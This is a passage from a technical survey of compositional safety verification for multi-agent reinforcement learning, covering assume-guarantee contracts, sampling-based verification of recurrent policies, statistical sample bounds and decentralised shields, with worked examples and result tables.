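The most immediate benefit is that existing tools accept the queries. If a trained network steered robot 1 in the corridor, the query would be whether some x₁ between −3 and −1 and some x₂ between 1 and 3 could make robot 1 leave its own range. The query covers a single decision, with bounds on the network's inputs and a condition on its output. If the robot's equation of motion is linear, the engineer can add it to the network as one more layer.

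With the circular rule, the number of queries also no longer depends on the number of time steps. Splitting the four-agent example from Hosseini and colleagues by agent and step gave 36 queries with up to 16 binary variables each. If the engineer finds guarantees that pass the induction step, one query per agent covers every step. That leaves four queries with at most 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 on/off patterns in total, and the proof holds for runs of any length. This is the best case, because it assumes that usable guarantees exist and, like the earlier count, leaves out the environment.

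No query needs the result of another, so they can all run in parallel, and the total time is then the time of the slowest query. Each query can also use a different tool. For example, an exact solver can check one robot's ReLU network, and a verifier that over-approximates can check another's tanh network. A joint query over both networks would need a single method that can handle both.

One proof covers all the agents if they have the same network and equation of motion and their contracts differ only in the agents' names. Symmetry can also reduce training. In *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two agents had to swap places on a grid without colliding. Because the grid and the agents' tasks were symmetric, the researchers trained one agent and derived the other's policy from it. They estimated success by simulation, so this example doesn't show that symmetry reduces the work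 of proof.

Separate proofs also reduce the work of re-verifying the system when one agent changes. A joint proof depends on every weight in every network, so retraining one robot invalidates the whole proof. With contracts, the proofs for the other robots depend only on the retrained robot's guarantee, so they still hold if its new network passes the check against that guarantee. If it fails, the engineer has to either retrain it again or weaken its guarantee and recheck the robots that relied on it.

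Contracts can include probabilities when certainty is not possible. *ScenicProver* (2025) assigns each contract the probability that a run satisfies it, counting runs in which the assumption fails as successes. A high probability can therefore mean that the assumption rarely holds, so an engineer has to check the assumption separately. For two agents, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses each agent's probabilistic guarantee to justify the other's assumption and derives a bound for the pair. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) proves a circular rule for probabilistic models.

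### Contracts as training targets

Engineers can also write the contracts first, then train each agent to meet its own. Klukas and Neary (2026) develop this approach in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* for teams whose members have different abilities. In their running example, a knight, a rook and a king move through a maze like the chess pieces and stand on coloured pressure plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne.

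An automaton describes the team task. Its states record the team's progress, and its transitions are events such as "someone presses the blue plate". The same event may occur at several points. On one route, the knight first presses the yellow plate alone, because only the knight can jump the walls around it. Later the rook has to press yellow while the knight holds blue. Klukas and Neary label each event with the state in which it occurs, so that they can assign the two yellow presses to different agents.

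They then create a small automaton for every labelled event, with only three states:

- *armed*: the team may still need the event later
- *active*: the event can happen now
- *resolved*: the team can no longer need it

They prove that these small automata, running together, reproduce the team automaton exactly. Every unfinished state of the team task has at least one event that can happen only there, and that event's automaton is active only in that state. The combined statuses of the automata therefore identify the team's current state. The theorem requires a deterministic task with a single final state that the team can reach from every other state. This construction produces a valid split directly, whereas earlier methods had to search through possible splits and test whether each preserved the task.

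A contract consists of a subtask (a set of events), the automaton that tracks it, a timeout and a required success probability for each event, and a rule for choosing the next event. An agent's policy meets the requirement for an event α if

min over entry states s of Pr(α happens within the timeout, starting from s) ≥ required probability

The entry states are the states that earlier events may have left the agent and the environment in. Because the minimum is taken over all of them, the next agent can start from any successful outcome of the previous one. If two agents meet separate contracts and their assignments are compatible, together they meet the combined contract. A new policy that meets the same contract can replace an old one without a new argument about the team.

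This is a simpler situation than robots reacting to one another. Only one event is in progress at a time, and Klukas and Neary assume that agents not working on it stay idle and don't interfere. In the maze, pieces can share a square. The guarantees therefore pass from one event to the next, and the method avoids the simultaneous interactions that make circular reasoning necessary. Klukas and Neary leave concurrent events to future work.

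In each round of the training algorithm, an optimiser assigns each event to an agent and sets how reliably the agent must perform it, so that the team can reach its overall target with as little further improvement as possible. The algorithm then trains the agents furthest below their requirements, measures their success rates and runs the optimiser again.

After about 0.94 million training steps in the maze, the king's estimated success rates were only 1% on its yellow plate and 55% on reaching the throne. The optimiser switched the team to another route and later gave some of the king's tasks to the knight. By 2.75 million steps, the six trained events on the new route had estimated success rates between 98% and 100%. If those rates held from every entry state, all six would succeed together at least 96% of the time.

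Klukas and Neary also tested the method on three benchmarks. In Cooperative Buttons, three agents open paths for each other, and two must hold a button together. In Four Buttons, two agents press four buttons, and pressing red before yellow ruins the task. In Asymmetric Advantages, two cooks on opposite sides of a kitchen prepare and deliver soup. They trained contract-based teams with five random seeds on each benchmark, and every team succeeded in all its final evaluations. The three baselines were less consistent. One gave every agent the full team task, one used a fixed split (ATAD), and one chose among ten splits (LOTaD). The contract-based teams sometimes took longer to finish because their agents act in turn.

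A separate timing test used three seeds and a short training budget. The table gives the median training time in seconds.

| Benchmark | Contract-based method | Three baselines | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative Buttons | 1.10 | 10.20–10.77 | 9.3–9.8 |
| Four Buttons | 1.89 | 14.09–15.70 | 7.5–8.3 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 132.02 | 1,368.63–1,447.00 | 10.4–11.0 |

The baselines thus took about 7 to 11 times as long to train, but nobody ran a verifier. The contract-based agents stored their policies in lookup tables, whereas the baselines trained neural networks, which takes more computation per step. The two groups also counted steps towards the budget differently. Klukas and Neary say the test doesn't isolate the effect of their method or measure the time needed to reach a given success rate.

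The theorem shows that the team will reach its target if every policy meets its contract, but the experiments again only estimate whether the policies do. The algorithm treats a policy as meeting its contract if it succeeds often enough in 128 trial runs from sampled entry states. Klukas and Neary state that these rates are not certified lower bounds, and certifying them would require a bound that holds for every entry state at once. Even a perfect score in the protocol's 50 final tests per seed is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 6%.

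## The case for estimating risk by sampling

Klukas and Neary ran trials because they had no proof that each policy met its contract. Another approach omits the proof and treats the sampled failure rate, with a statistical guarantee, as the verification result. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue for this approach when verifying recurrent policies, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next. They consider exact verification of such policies computationally infeasible, so their method, RNN-ProVe, estimates what share of a policy's possible hidden states leads to bad behaviour.

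### Feasible hidden states

A robot with a recurrent policy may turn left at an obstacle after one history and drive straight on after another. Verifying its behaviour there requires checking every hidden state the robot could have on arrival. Marzari and Marchesini call a hidden state feasible if some real history of observations and actions under the trained policy produces it.

In the toy network from Hosseini and colleagues, the hidden state z is always 0, but interval arithmetic allows any value from 0 to 3 after three steps. If a policy did something dangerous whenever z exceeded 2, an interval-based verifier would raise a false alarm. A program that drew z uniformly between 0 and 3 would report a failure rate of one third, although the true rate is zero.

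### Why exact measurement is hard

Most verifiers report only whether any input makes the network break the rule. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) point out in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that this yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish between two networks that both fail, even if one fails far more often. They therefore define the violation rate, the share of permitted inputs on which a network breaks the rule.

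The exact method uses an ordinary verifier to check whether a region contains any violating input and whether it contains any safe one. If the region contains both, the method halves it and checks each half the same way. For a toy network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01, it counts 8,951 violations among the 10,201 possible input pairs, a rate of 87.7%.

The number of regions can grow very quickly, and the paper proves that the counting problem is #P-complete. Problems in #P involve counting solutions rather than just deciding whether one exists, as in NP. The proof turns a logical formula into a network so that each way of making the formula true corresponds to one violating input. Counting the violating inputs would therefore count the formula's solutions, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

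Marzari and Marchesini extend this result to recurrent policies. If the observation is fixed, a single step of a recurrent network is an ordinary function from hidden state to action. Measuring the set of hidden states that cause a violation is therefore at least as hard as the original counting problem, which makes it #P-hard even for one step.

Sampling can save a lot of time on such problems. The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares methods for mapping the unsafe inputs of feed-forward networks. On the VCAS aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while a probabilistic one found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

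Exact safety proofs are still possible despite the #P-hardness of measuring the violating set, because a proof only has to show that the set is empty. The agents in the four-agent, nine-step test by Hosseini and colleagues were also recurrent, and the exact solver gave definite answers. Their networks were similar in size to those in the RNN-ProVe experiments, which had 4 to 32 recurrent units. But the RNN-ProVe networks used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose smooth functions don't fit an exact encoding.

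### How RNN-ProVe works

While the policy is training, RNN-ProVe records which hidden states occur in which states of the environment. It uses these records to train a classifier, a second neural network that predicts whether a given environment state and hidden state can occur together.

To check the policy in a particular state, RNN-ProVe draws many random hidden states and discards those the classifier rejects. It feeds each remaining hidden state to the policy, together with the observation for the state being checked, and calculates the share that lead to the undesired action.

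The result comes with an error margin ε and a confidence level 1 − δ. At 99% confidence, for example, the procedure should produce an estimate within the margin at least 99 times in 100. The margin has three parts:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

Here ê is the classifier's error rate on held-out examples, ε_clf allows for random error in measuring that rate, and ε_ver allows for random error in sampling the hidden states. In the paper's worked example, ê is 1% and ε_clf and ε_ver are 2 percentage points each, for a total margin of 5 points. Achieving this margin at 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 held-out examples and about as many accepted hidden states.

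### What the experiments found

Marzari and Marchesini tested two kinds of grid world. In the navigation task, a single agent crosses a grid with obstacles on about 20% of its cells and sees only the neighbouring cells. A violation is a move that leads to a collision. In BoxPushing, two agents have to push a large box together, and each sees only the cell in front of it. A violation occurs when an agent stands in front of the box but doesn't push.

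The experiments compared RNN-ProVe with two baselines on ten trained policies per task. The first baseline adapts an existing verifier for recurrent networks to measure the violating set exactly, and uses the same classifier as RNN-ProVe to decide which hidden states are feasible. The second samples hidden states without a classifier. RNN-ProVe and the second baseline each used one million random hidden states. The table shows the average violation rates.

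| Task | Agents | Exact baseline | Sampling without classifier | RNN-ProVe, with margin at 99% confidence | RNN-ProVe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 1 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% ± 1.0 points | 0.027 s |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 1 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% ± 1.05 points | 0.021 s |
| Navigation, 16×16 | 1 | none after 45 minutes | 4.94% | 0.79% ± 2.61 points | 0.022 s |
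| BoxPushing, 10×10 | 2 | not run | not run | 1.18% ± 1.76 points | 0.018 s |
| BoxPushing, 20×20 | 2 | not run | not run | 1.73% ± 2.12 points | 0.048 s |

On the two smaller navigation grids, RNN-ProVe came within 0.4 points of the exact baseline and ran thousands of times faster, not counting the time to train the classifier. Sampling without the classifier overstated the violation rate on all three navigation grids, by a factor of about 17 on the smallest.

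The 4×4 grid was small enough to work out exactly which hidden states were feasible. With that information in place of the classifier, the exact baseline gave 1.44% instead of 1.43%, so using the classifier made almost no difference to the result. The larger grids had no such check.

The BoxPushing results are less informative because both margins are larger than the estimates. On the 10×10 grid, the stated range is 0 to 2.94%.

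### How much depends on the classifier

More samples can't remove the classifier's errors. On the 16×16 grid it was wrong 1.64% of the time, so the margin could never fall below 1.64 percentage points. The classifier also learns only from histories that occurred during training, so it may reject feasible hidden states that the agent never reached in training.

In addition, the theorem behind the margins concerns violating states as a share of all hidden states, but the table gives them as a share of those the classifier accepted. On the 8×8 grid, the classifier accepted 110,293 of the million candidates. The violations were 13.37% of the accepted states but only about 1.5% of all candidates, a difference far larger than the stated margin of 1.05 points.

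A small error rate among all candidates can be a large one among the accepted states. On the 16×16 grid, an error rate of 1.64% would mean 16,400 mistakes in a million candidates. If all of these were infeasible states that the classifier accepted, they would make up 13% of the 127,015 accepted states. The close match with the exact baseline is therefore better evidence for the method than the published margins are, but it covers only the two smaller grids, and on the 8×8 grid the baseline used the same classifier.

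The violation rate counts every accepted hidden state equally, whether the history that leads to it is common or very rare, so it can differ from the crash rate. A policy with a violation rate of 13% might crash in far fewer than 13% of its runs, or in more.

### From one agent to a team

Like the survey, Marzari and Marchesini count a cooperative team as in violation if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state in which it breaks its own requirement. They also score the team by the violation rate of its worst agent. Each policy uses only its own observation and hidden state, so RNN-ProVe can check the agents separately and in parallel.

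The team's score can be much lower than the probability that at least one agent will fail. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of a violation at some moment, the score is 1%, but if the violations are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

### How many samples a team needs

Hoeffding's inequality, which RNN-ProVe uses for its margins, limits how far an average of N independent samples is likely to stray from the true value. If p is the true violation rate and p̂ the observed one, then

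Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to at most δ gives the number of samples:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 0.01 at 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001 and N is 7.601 / 0.0002, or about 38,000.

With 100 agents, all 100 estimates have to be within the margin. The chance that at least one is outside it is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so a δ of 0.001 / 100 = 0.00001 for each agent is enough. This raises the number of samples per agent to 12.206 / 0.0002, or about 61,000.

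| Agents | Samples per agent | Samples for the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 495,000 |
| 100 | 61,000 | 6.1 million |
| 1,000 | 73,000 | 73 million |

Each tenfold increase in team size adds about 11,500 samples per agent, so the number of samples per agent grows only logarithmically. The total for the team grows slightly faster than the number of agents, but far more slowly than the work for a joint proof, which grows exponentially in the worst case. For RNN-ProVe, these figures count only accepted hidden states. On the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted about one candidate in eight, so 38,000 accepted states would take about 300,000 candidates.

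The logarithmic growth depends on keeping the same one-point margin for every agent. To keep the chance of any violation in a team of 100 below 1%, an engineer might limit each agent to a chance below 0.01%. With a margin that small, Hoeffding's bound requires about 610 million samples per agent.

Other bounds need fewer samples than the Hoeffding bound. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call the Hoeffding bound inefficient for estimating probabilities and recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures. The saving is largest when the samples contain no failures. If one agent's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failure in 688 samples would be 0.99⁶⁸⁸, or just under 0.1%. So 688 failure-free samples are enough to show, at 99.9% confidence,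 that the agent's rate is below 1%. For 100 agents with a limit of 0.01% each, about 115,000 failure-free samples per agent would be enough.

### Sampling whole runs instead

RNN-ProVe checks one decision at a fixed observation, so it can't give the probability that a team completes a run without a collision. Statistical model checking estimates this probability by simulating whole runs and counting the failures. Budde and colleagues describe it as a response to state explosion, because a simulator needs to keep only the current run in memory, however many joint states exist.

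The same sample-size formula applies to whole runs. *RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, uses it to estimate the probability of reaching an unsafe state within H steps. The formula doesn't depend on H or the number of agents. About 38,000 independent runs can therefore estimate a team's collision probability to within one percentage point at 99.9% confidence, whether the team has two robots or 100. Longer runs and larger teams only make each run slower to simulate. Sampling also doesn't need a feasibility classifier, since every hidden state in a simulated run results from an actual history.

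Sampling the team as a whole also avoids adding up separate risks. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* estimates a collision probability of 0.38% for seven simulated drones from runs of the whole team. Adding up separate estimates for the 21 pairs gives a similar 0.41%. With ten drones there are 45 pairs, and at about 0.03% each, the sum would be 1.35%, which exceeds the study's 1% safety limit even if the team's true risk were below it.

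A guarantee from sampling covers only the conditions from which the runs were drawn. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested single policies in simulation, with 10,000 runs per condition and a 5% limit on the failure rate. A run failed if the policy missed its goal or exceeded a safety budget. One policy for a simulated car failed in 4.59% of runs under normal conditions, but it was rejected because the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its failure rate was 5.12%. With slight noise in the sensor readings, the same policy failed in 56.48% of runs. An exact proof also covers combinations of disturbances that its model allows but random sampling would almost never produce.

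### Rare failures

If a policy fails in one decision out of a million, a sample of 38,000 independent decisions has a 96% chance of containing no failure. At one decision per second, that policy would still fail about once every 12 days.

Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that their method is less effective when violations are extremely rare, because the number of samples required grows with 1/ε². Under Hoeffding's bound, a margin ε of one in a million would take about 3.8 trillion samples. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, 6.9 million samples without a failure would be enough to show that the violation rate is below one in a million, but a single failure among them would raise the upper bound above one in a million.

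*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) describes the same trade-off for certificates, functions whose local conditions imply that a system is safe. Its sampling method scales to larger systems than its exact one but can't rule out a small set of states where the conditions fail. Rare events are difficult for exact methods too. The survey by Marzari and colleagues lists rare failures over long horizons as an open problem, partly because worst-case methods often over-approximate them too heavily to give a useful answer.

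## When separate checks prove that the team is safe

Two robots drive towards each other along a line, starting between 3 and 5 metres apart. If d is the current distance between them in metres, each robot moves forward by 0.5 · max(0, d − 2) at every step, which is half of any distance beyond 2 metres. The team is safe as long as d is at least 1 metre.

A joint check includes both robots' rules of motion. Together the robots reduce the gap d by max(0, d − 2), so d is exactly 2 after one step. Neither robot moves at that distance, so d stays at 2 forever.

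A separate check on robot 1 replaces robot 2's controller with an assumption about how far robot 2 can move. If the engineer knows only that robot 2 can't physically move more than 3 metres per step, the check has to allow for a move of that size. From a distance of 5 metres, robot 1 moves 1.5 metres and robot 2 might move 3, which leaves half a metre. From 3 metres, robot 1 moves 0.5 metres and robot 2 might again move 3, which gives a distance of −0.5 metres and means that the robots would have driven through each other. The check raises a false alarm from every starting distance.

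A tighter limit on robot 2's movement is enough to prove the first step safe, but not the second. Robot 2 never moves more than 1.5 metres when d is 5 or less, and a query on its controller can prove that. The next distance is then at least d − 0.5(d − 2) − 1.5, or 0.5d − 0.5, which is 1 when the robots start 3 metres apart and 2 when they start 5 metres apart. But the check on the second step has to allow any distance from 1 to 3.5 metres, and at a distance of 1 a move of 1.5 metres would cause a crash. A smaller constant limit would be false, because robot 2 moves 1.5 metres when d is 5.

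Now suppose the check assumes that robot 2 moves at most 0.5 · max(0, d − 2). The distance at the next step is then at least d − max(0, d − 2), which is the smaller of d and 2. Robots that are at least 2 metres apart at one step are therefore at least 2 metres apart at the next, so a single query proves safety for every step.

| Assumption about robot 2's move | Distance after step 1 | Distance after step 2 | Result |
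|---|---|---|---|
| At most 3 | −0.5 to 3.5 | not needed | False alarm at step 1 |
| At most 1.5 | 1 to 3.5 | −0.5 to 2.75 | False alarm at step 2 |
| At most 0.5 · max(0, d − 2) | 2 to 3.5 | 2 to 2.75 | Safe for every step |
| None (joint check) | 2 | 2 | Safe for every step |

All three assumptions are true of robot 2. The two constants fail because robot 2 makes long moves only when the robots are far apart, and a constant leaves that out. Safety depends on how the length of a move relates to the distance between the robots, so the contract has to state that relation.

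It doesn't have to describe robot 2 exactly, though. If each robot moves at most 0.5 · (d − 1), half of the distance beyond the safety limit, together they close the gap by at most d − 1, which leaves at least 1 metre. Both controllers satisfy this bound with half a metre to spare whenever d is 2 or more.

### Safe choices that do not factor

The robots' contract works because any move it permits robot 1 is safe with any move it permits robot 2. Many teams have no natural rule of this kind. In the smallest example, from *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding*, two agents each choose 0 or 1 at the same moment, and only (1, 1) is unsafe. Choosing 1 is like entering a doorway wide enough for only one robot.

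Separate rules that let agent 1 choose any action in U₁ and agent 2 any action in U₂ permit every pair in U₁ × U₂. If each agent may choose only actions that are safe whatever its teammate does, both must choose 0, and neither ever goes through the door. If (1, 0) gives the team the highest reward, these rules forbid the best safe choice. No other pair of rules can permit exactly the three safe combinations, because rules that allow both (1, 0) and (0, 1) also allow the unsafe pair (1, 1).

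Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, use nearly the same example to show how a split can go wrong. The pair of numbers is the state of the system, and each agent observes only its own number. For the split to be sound, a value may count as safe only if every state containing it is safe, which leaves only 0. If a value counted as safe whenever it occurred in some safe state, both 0 and 1 would pass for both agents, and they could reach the unsafe state (1, 1) without either breaking its rule.

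The loss grows with the number of agents. With ten robots at the door, 11 joint choices are safe: either everyone waits or exactly one of the ten enters. Separate rules can keep at most two of these choices, because only one robot can have permission to enter.

A shared budget has the same structure. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, points out that two agents with a joint budget of 10 may each make a valid-looking purchase of 6 and together spend 12. Fixed quotas of 5 each prevent this, but they also rule out some purchases that fit the budget. If the agents spend whole amounts, 66 pairs of purchases fit, and the quotas allow only 36 of them. Telling the agents the running total isn't a reliable substitute. In one of Heng's tests, a team of language-model agents shared a limit of 20 commands. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials without a live count, and in four out of five when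 the agents could see one. The violations stopped only when the software around the agents refused the twenty-first command.

### Giving one agent the right of way

Much of the work on this problem concerns shields, which are programs that filter an agent's actions while the system runs. A shield either hides unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards. A central shield checks the whole team's joint action. It can allow all three safe combinations at the door, but the agents must then communicate at every step.

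*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) notes that the computation needed for a central shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. It instead proposes factored shields, each covering one part of the state space rather than one agent. Agents join and leave a shield as they cross its borders, and the algorithm checks that the shields' decisions are compatible. Brorholt and colleagues add that this method saves little computation unless very few agents ever interact.

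*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) gives an algorithm that splits a finished central shield into one shield per agent, so the agents don't need to communicate. In each situation, the algorithm picks one safe joint action, then tries to add actions one agent at a time. It accepts a new action only if every combination with the other agents' allowed actions is safe. Each agent must also be able to tell which state the shield will be in next without knowing what the others did.

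At the door, suppose the algorithm starts from (0, 0) and considers agent 1 first. Adding 1 for agent 1 brings in only (1, 0), which is safe, so the algorithm accepts it. Adding 1 for agent 2 would then bring in (1, 1), so the algorithm rejects it. Agent 1 may enter and agent 2 has to wait. If the algorithm considers agent 2 first, the roles are reversed, and the team can no longer choose the profitable (1, 0). Melcer and colleagues call the outcome a "right of way" and acknowledge that some of the algorithm's choices are arbitrary. These choices don't affect safety, but they may affect how well the team performs.

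In tests with two agents on a grid, the central shield allowed an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the split shields allowed 22.07. The average loss looks small partly because the agents are rarely in each other's way. Teams with split shields had no collisions and earned about as much reward as teams with a central shield, with neither consistently ahead. In a second task, with momentum and random starting positions, unshielded agents that couldn't observe their speed broke the safety rule about 116 times per 100 test episodes.

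The proof behind these shields is still joint, because the algorithm starts from a central shield. Before simplification, the central shield had 71,130 states for the two-agent grid and 170,348 for the version with momentum. The guarantee also depends on the model of the environment. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones.

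### What each agent can observe

The split shields from 2022 require all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) call this a strong assumption that most real tasks don't satisfy. Their paper, *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, extends the approach to agents that observe different things.

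*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives an extreme example of how much observation matters. Two agents have to reach their targets on a small grid without colliding, but their observations never change. A shield that uses only the current observation would have to permit the same actions at every step, and no fixed set of actions is both safe and useful here. Yang and Yoshida instead fix a sequence of safe states in advance. Each agent's shield tracks how far the sequence has progressed, so the agents coordinate without seeing each other. A model checker confirmed that the probability of a collision was zero.

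They then tested more general shields on random 4×4 grids with nine obstacles. In each situation, the method looks for the largest set of safe joint actions that can be expressed as separate permissions for each agent. The agents chose at random among the actions their shields allowed. "Shield failure" means that a shield could find no action guaranteed to be safe.

| Agents | Observation radius | Collisions | Shield failure | All targets reached |
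|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

Without shields, two agents collided in 72.7% of runs and three in 96.9%. A stricter shield never failed in these tests, but it mostly kept the agents in place, and two agents reached their targets in only about 5% of runs.

This limit applies more to shields than to proofs about finished networks. A shield has to determine which actions to allow while the system is running, using what its agent can observe. A verifier has access to the whole model, so a contract may refer to facts the agent never observes, provided the network's actions satisfy the contract.

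### Assumptions in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues compute a small shield for each agent from the variables that the agent observes, instead of using a central shield. The agents have a fixed order, and each may rely only on the agents before it. Agent 3, for example, may rely on agents 1 and 2. This is the chain form of the assume-guarantee rule, except that the engineer writes the guarantees before the shields exist.

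Their main example is a line of cars, numbered from back to front. Every car except the front one has an agent that can brake, coast or accelerate once a second. The gap between neighbouring cars must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. Making each agent responsible for the gap to the car ahead works only for the rearmost agent. The other agents can't stop the car behind from hitting theirs. In this model a crash brings both cars to a standstill, so the car that was hit can no longer control its distance to the car ahead.

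The solution is for each car to assume that the car behind won't hit it, which the shield of the car behind guarantees. The rearmost car needs no assumption because nothing is behind it. The cars then don't need to communicate while driving.

Brorholt and colleagues tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled by agents, with a maximum gap of 200 metres. They stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. At the same maximum gap, one separate shield took 6.5 seconds to compute, and because all the agents have the same task, it served all nine agents in a line of ten cars. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres for the three cars, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

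The team rule doesn't always supply the guarantees so directly. In a second example, ten connected chemical production units must not overflow, and the two that supply consumers must never run empty. One of these two can't be kept from running empty by its own shield alone, because its outside supplier delivers less than the consumer may demand. Brorholt and colleagues therefore added a guarantee that none of the ten units runs empty, which is stricter than the team rule. Each unit's shield could then assume that the units feeding it wouldn't run empty, and computing all the shields took less than a second.

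In both examples the researchers wrote the guarantees by hand. Separate shields are faster, but they can also be more restrictive, because they have to exclude some combinations of actions that a central shield can allow.

### Whether the order is necessary

Kanno, Hoshino and Hatanaka (2026), in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions*, give an exact condition for one class of problems. Each agent has a requirement on its own behaviour over a fixed horizon, and the team succeeds if every agent meets its requirement. The agents work in groups, and each group makes assumptions about its neighbours outside the group. Kanno and colleagues prove that meeting all the group contracts ensures team success if and only if two conditions hold:

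- Every behaviour that meets an agent's requirement also satisfies whatever other groups assume about that agent.
- The assumptions that a neighbour could possibly violate don't form a cycle between groups.

The second condition is compatible with the circular rule, which lets agents rely on each other, because the circular rule demands more of each contract. Suppose two robots in a corridor each have the contract "I stay on my side throughout the run if you stay on yours". If both cross over, neither has broken its contract, because each contract applies only if the other robot stays on its side. The circular rule's one-step delay prevents this, because neither robot can be the first to cross.

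Kanno and colleagues regard that stronger demand as a drawback because no known method can design controllers that satisfy it for all the requirements they consider. Once a network is trained, however, a verifier can check the demand directly, one step at a time. Circular contracts with this timing are therefore still an option for finished controllers, although the theorem rules out circular contracts without it.

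The theorem also applies only to requirements that each concern one agent's own behaviour. It doesn't cover "these two robots stay a metre apart" unless someone first turns that into separate requirements, such as each robot keeping to its own side of the corridor.

When single-agent contracts are too weak, larger groups of agents can help. Kanno and colleagues simulated 12 agents in a ring, each controlling two water tanks and a pump that also feeds a neighbour's tank. An optimiser planned each group's actions and treated pumps outside the group as disturbances. A positive margin means the plan met the requirements with room to spare.

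| Groups | Slowest group's computation | Smallest margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve of 1 agent | 0.34 s | −2.18 | Most groups fail |
| Three of 4 | 5.28 s | −1.76 | One group fails |
| Two of 6 | 27.28 s | +1.24 | All succeed |
| One of 12 | 161.89 s | +2.83 | Succeeds |
| Four, of 4, 2, 3 and 3 | 5.44 s | +0.82 | All succeed |

The last grouping does well because only agents with loose requirements have a neighbour outside their own group. These controllers contain no neural networks, but an engineer verifying neural networks faces the same choice, and could check tightly coupled agents jointly and use contracts between the groups.

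For cooperative tasks, *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) presents a related theorem. If the team task is equivalent to all the local tasks running in parallel, and the agents synchronise on the events they share, then the team succeeds exactly when every agent does. If Vᵢ is agent i's probability of success and V is the team's, then

max(0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)) ≤ V ≤ min(V₁, …, V_N)

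If three agents each succeed 98% of the time, the team succeeds between 94% and 98% of the time. For 100 agents at 99% each, the lower bound is zero. Local success rates can therefore leave a large team's success rate almost entirely uncertain, even when splitting the team check into separate checks is logically exact.

### Circular contracts certified together

Neither a fixed order nor an arbitrary right of way is ideal for agents that depend on each other and need to coordinate well. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli's *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets every agent rely on all the others and checks all their promises at once.

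A contract in their method lists one obligation per agent, written in a temporal logic for properties of the form "this never happens". Together, the obligations must imply the team's safety rule. For the doorway, the useful contract is "agent 2 always chooses 0", with no restriction on agent 1. Agent 1 may then choose 1, which recovers (1, 0).

The method turns each obligation into a monitor, a small automaton that enters a bad state once a run has irreparably broken the obligation. It then combines the environment's states S with the monitors' states Q₁, …, Qₙ:

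X = S × Q₁ × … × Qₙ

An element of X records the situation of the whole team and the status of every promise. The algorithm has to find the part of X in which separate permissions can keep the team for ever. A set of separate permissions, with at least one action for each agent, is a "rectangle", because the joint actions it allows form a product. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start with W equal to all of X.
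2. Remove every element in which some monitor is in a bad state.
3. Remove every element that has no rectangle whose joint actions all lead only to elements still in W.
4. Repeat the third step until W stops shrinking.

The result is a fixed point, since another round would change nothing. If the fixed point contains the starting state, the contract is certified. For each remaining element, the algorithm selects a rectangle and gives each agent its own side of the rectangle as an action mask, which lists the actions that agent may choose from.

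Under the doorway contract, with a state that records the last actions, the rectangle {0, 1} × {0} passes the test. The rectangle {0} × {0, 1} fails because (0, 1) violates agent 2's obligation under the contract, even though both joint actions in the rectangle avoid a collision.

Safety again follows by induction over time. The team starts inside W, and every joint action the masks allow keeps it there, so no agent ever breaks its obligation. The agents don't have to communicate while acting, but each must be able to compute its own mask from the active contract and its own observations.

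Several contracts may be safe but lead to different rewards. Adalat and colleagues therefore run a bounded search through as many as 12,001 candidates and certify a library of contracts before training. During training, an algorithm tries the certified contracts and gradually selects those with higher team rewards more often. It switches contracts only between episodes, so each episode runs under a single certified contract.

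### What the experiments tested

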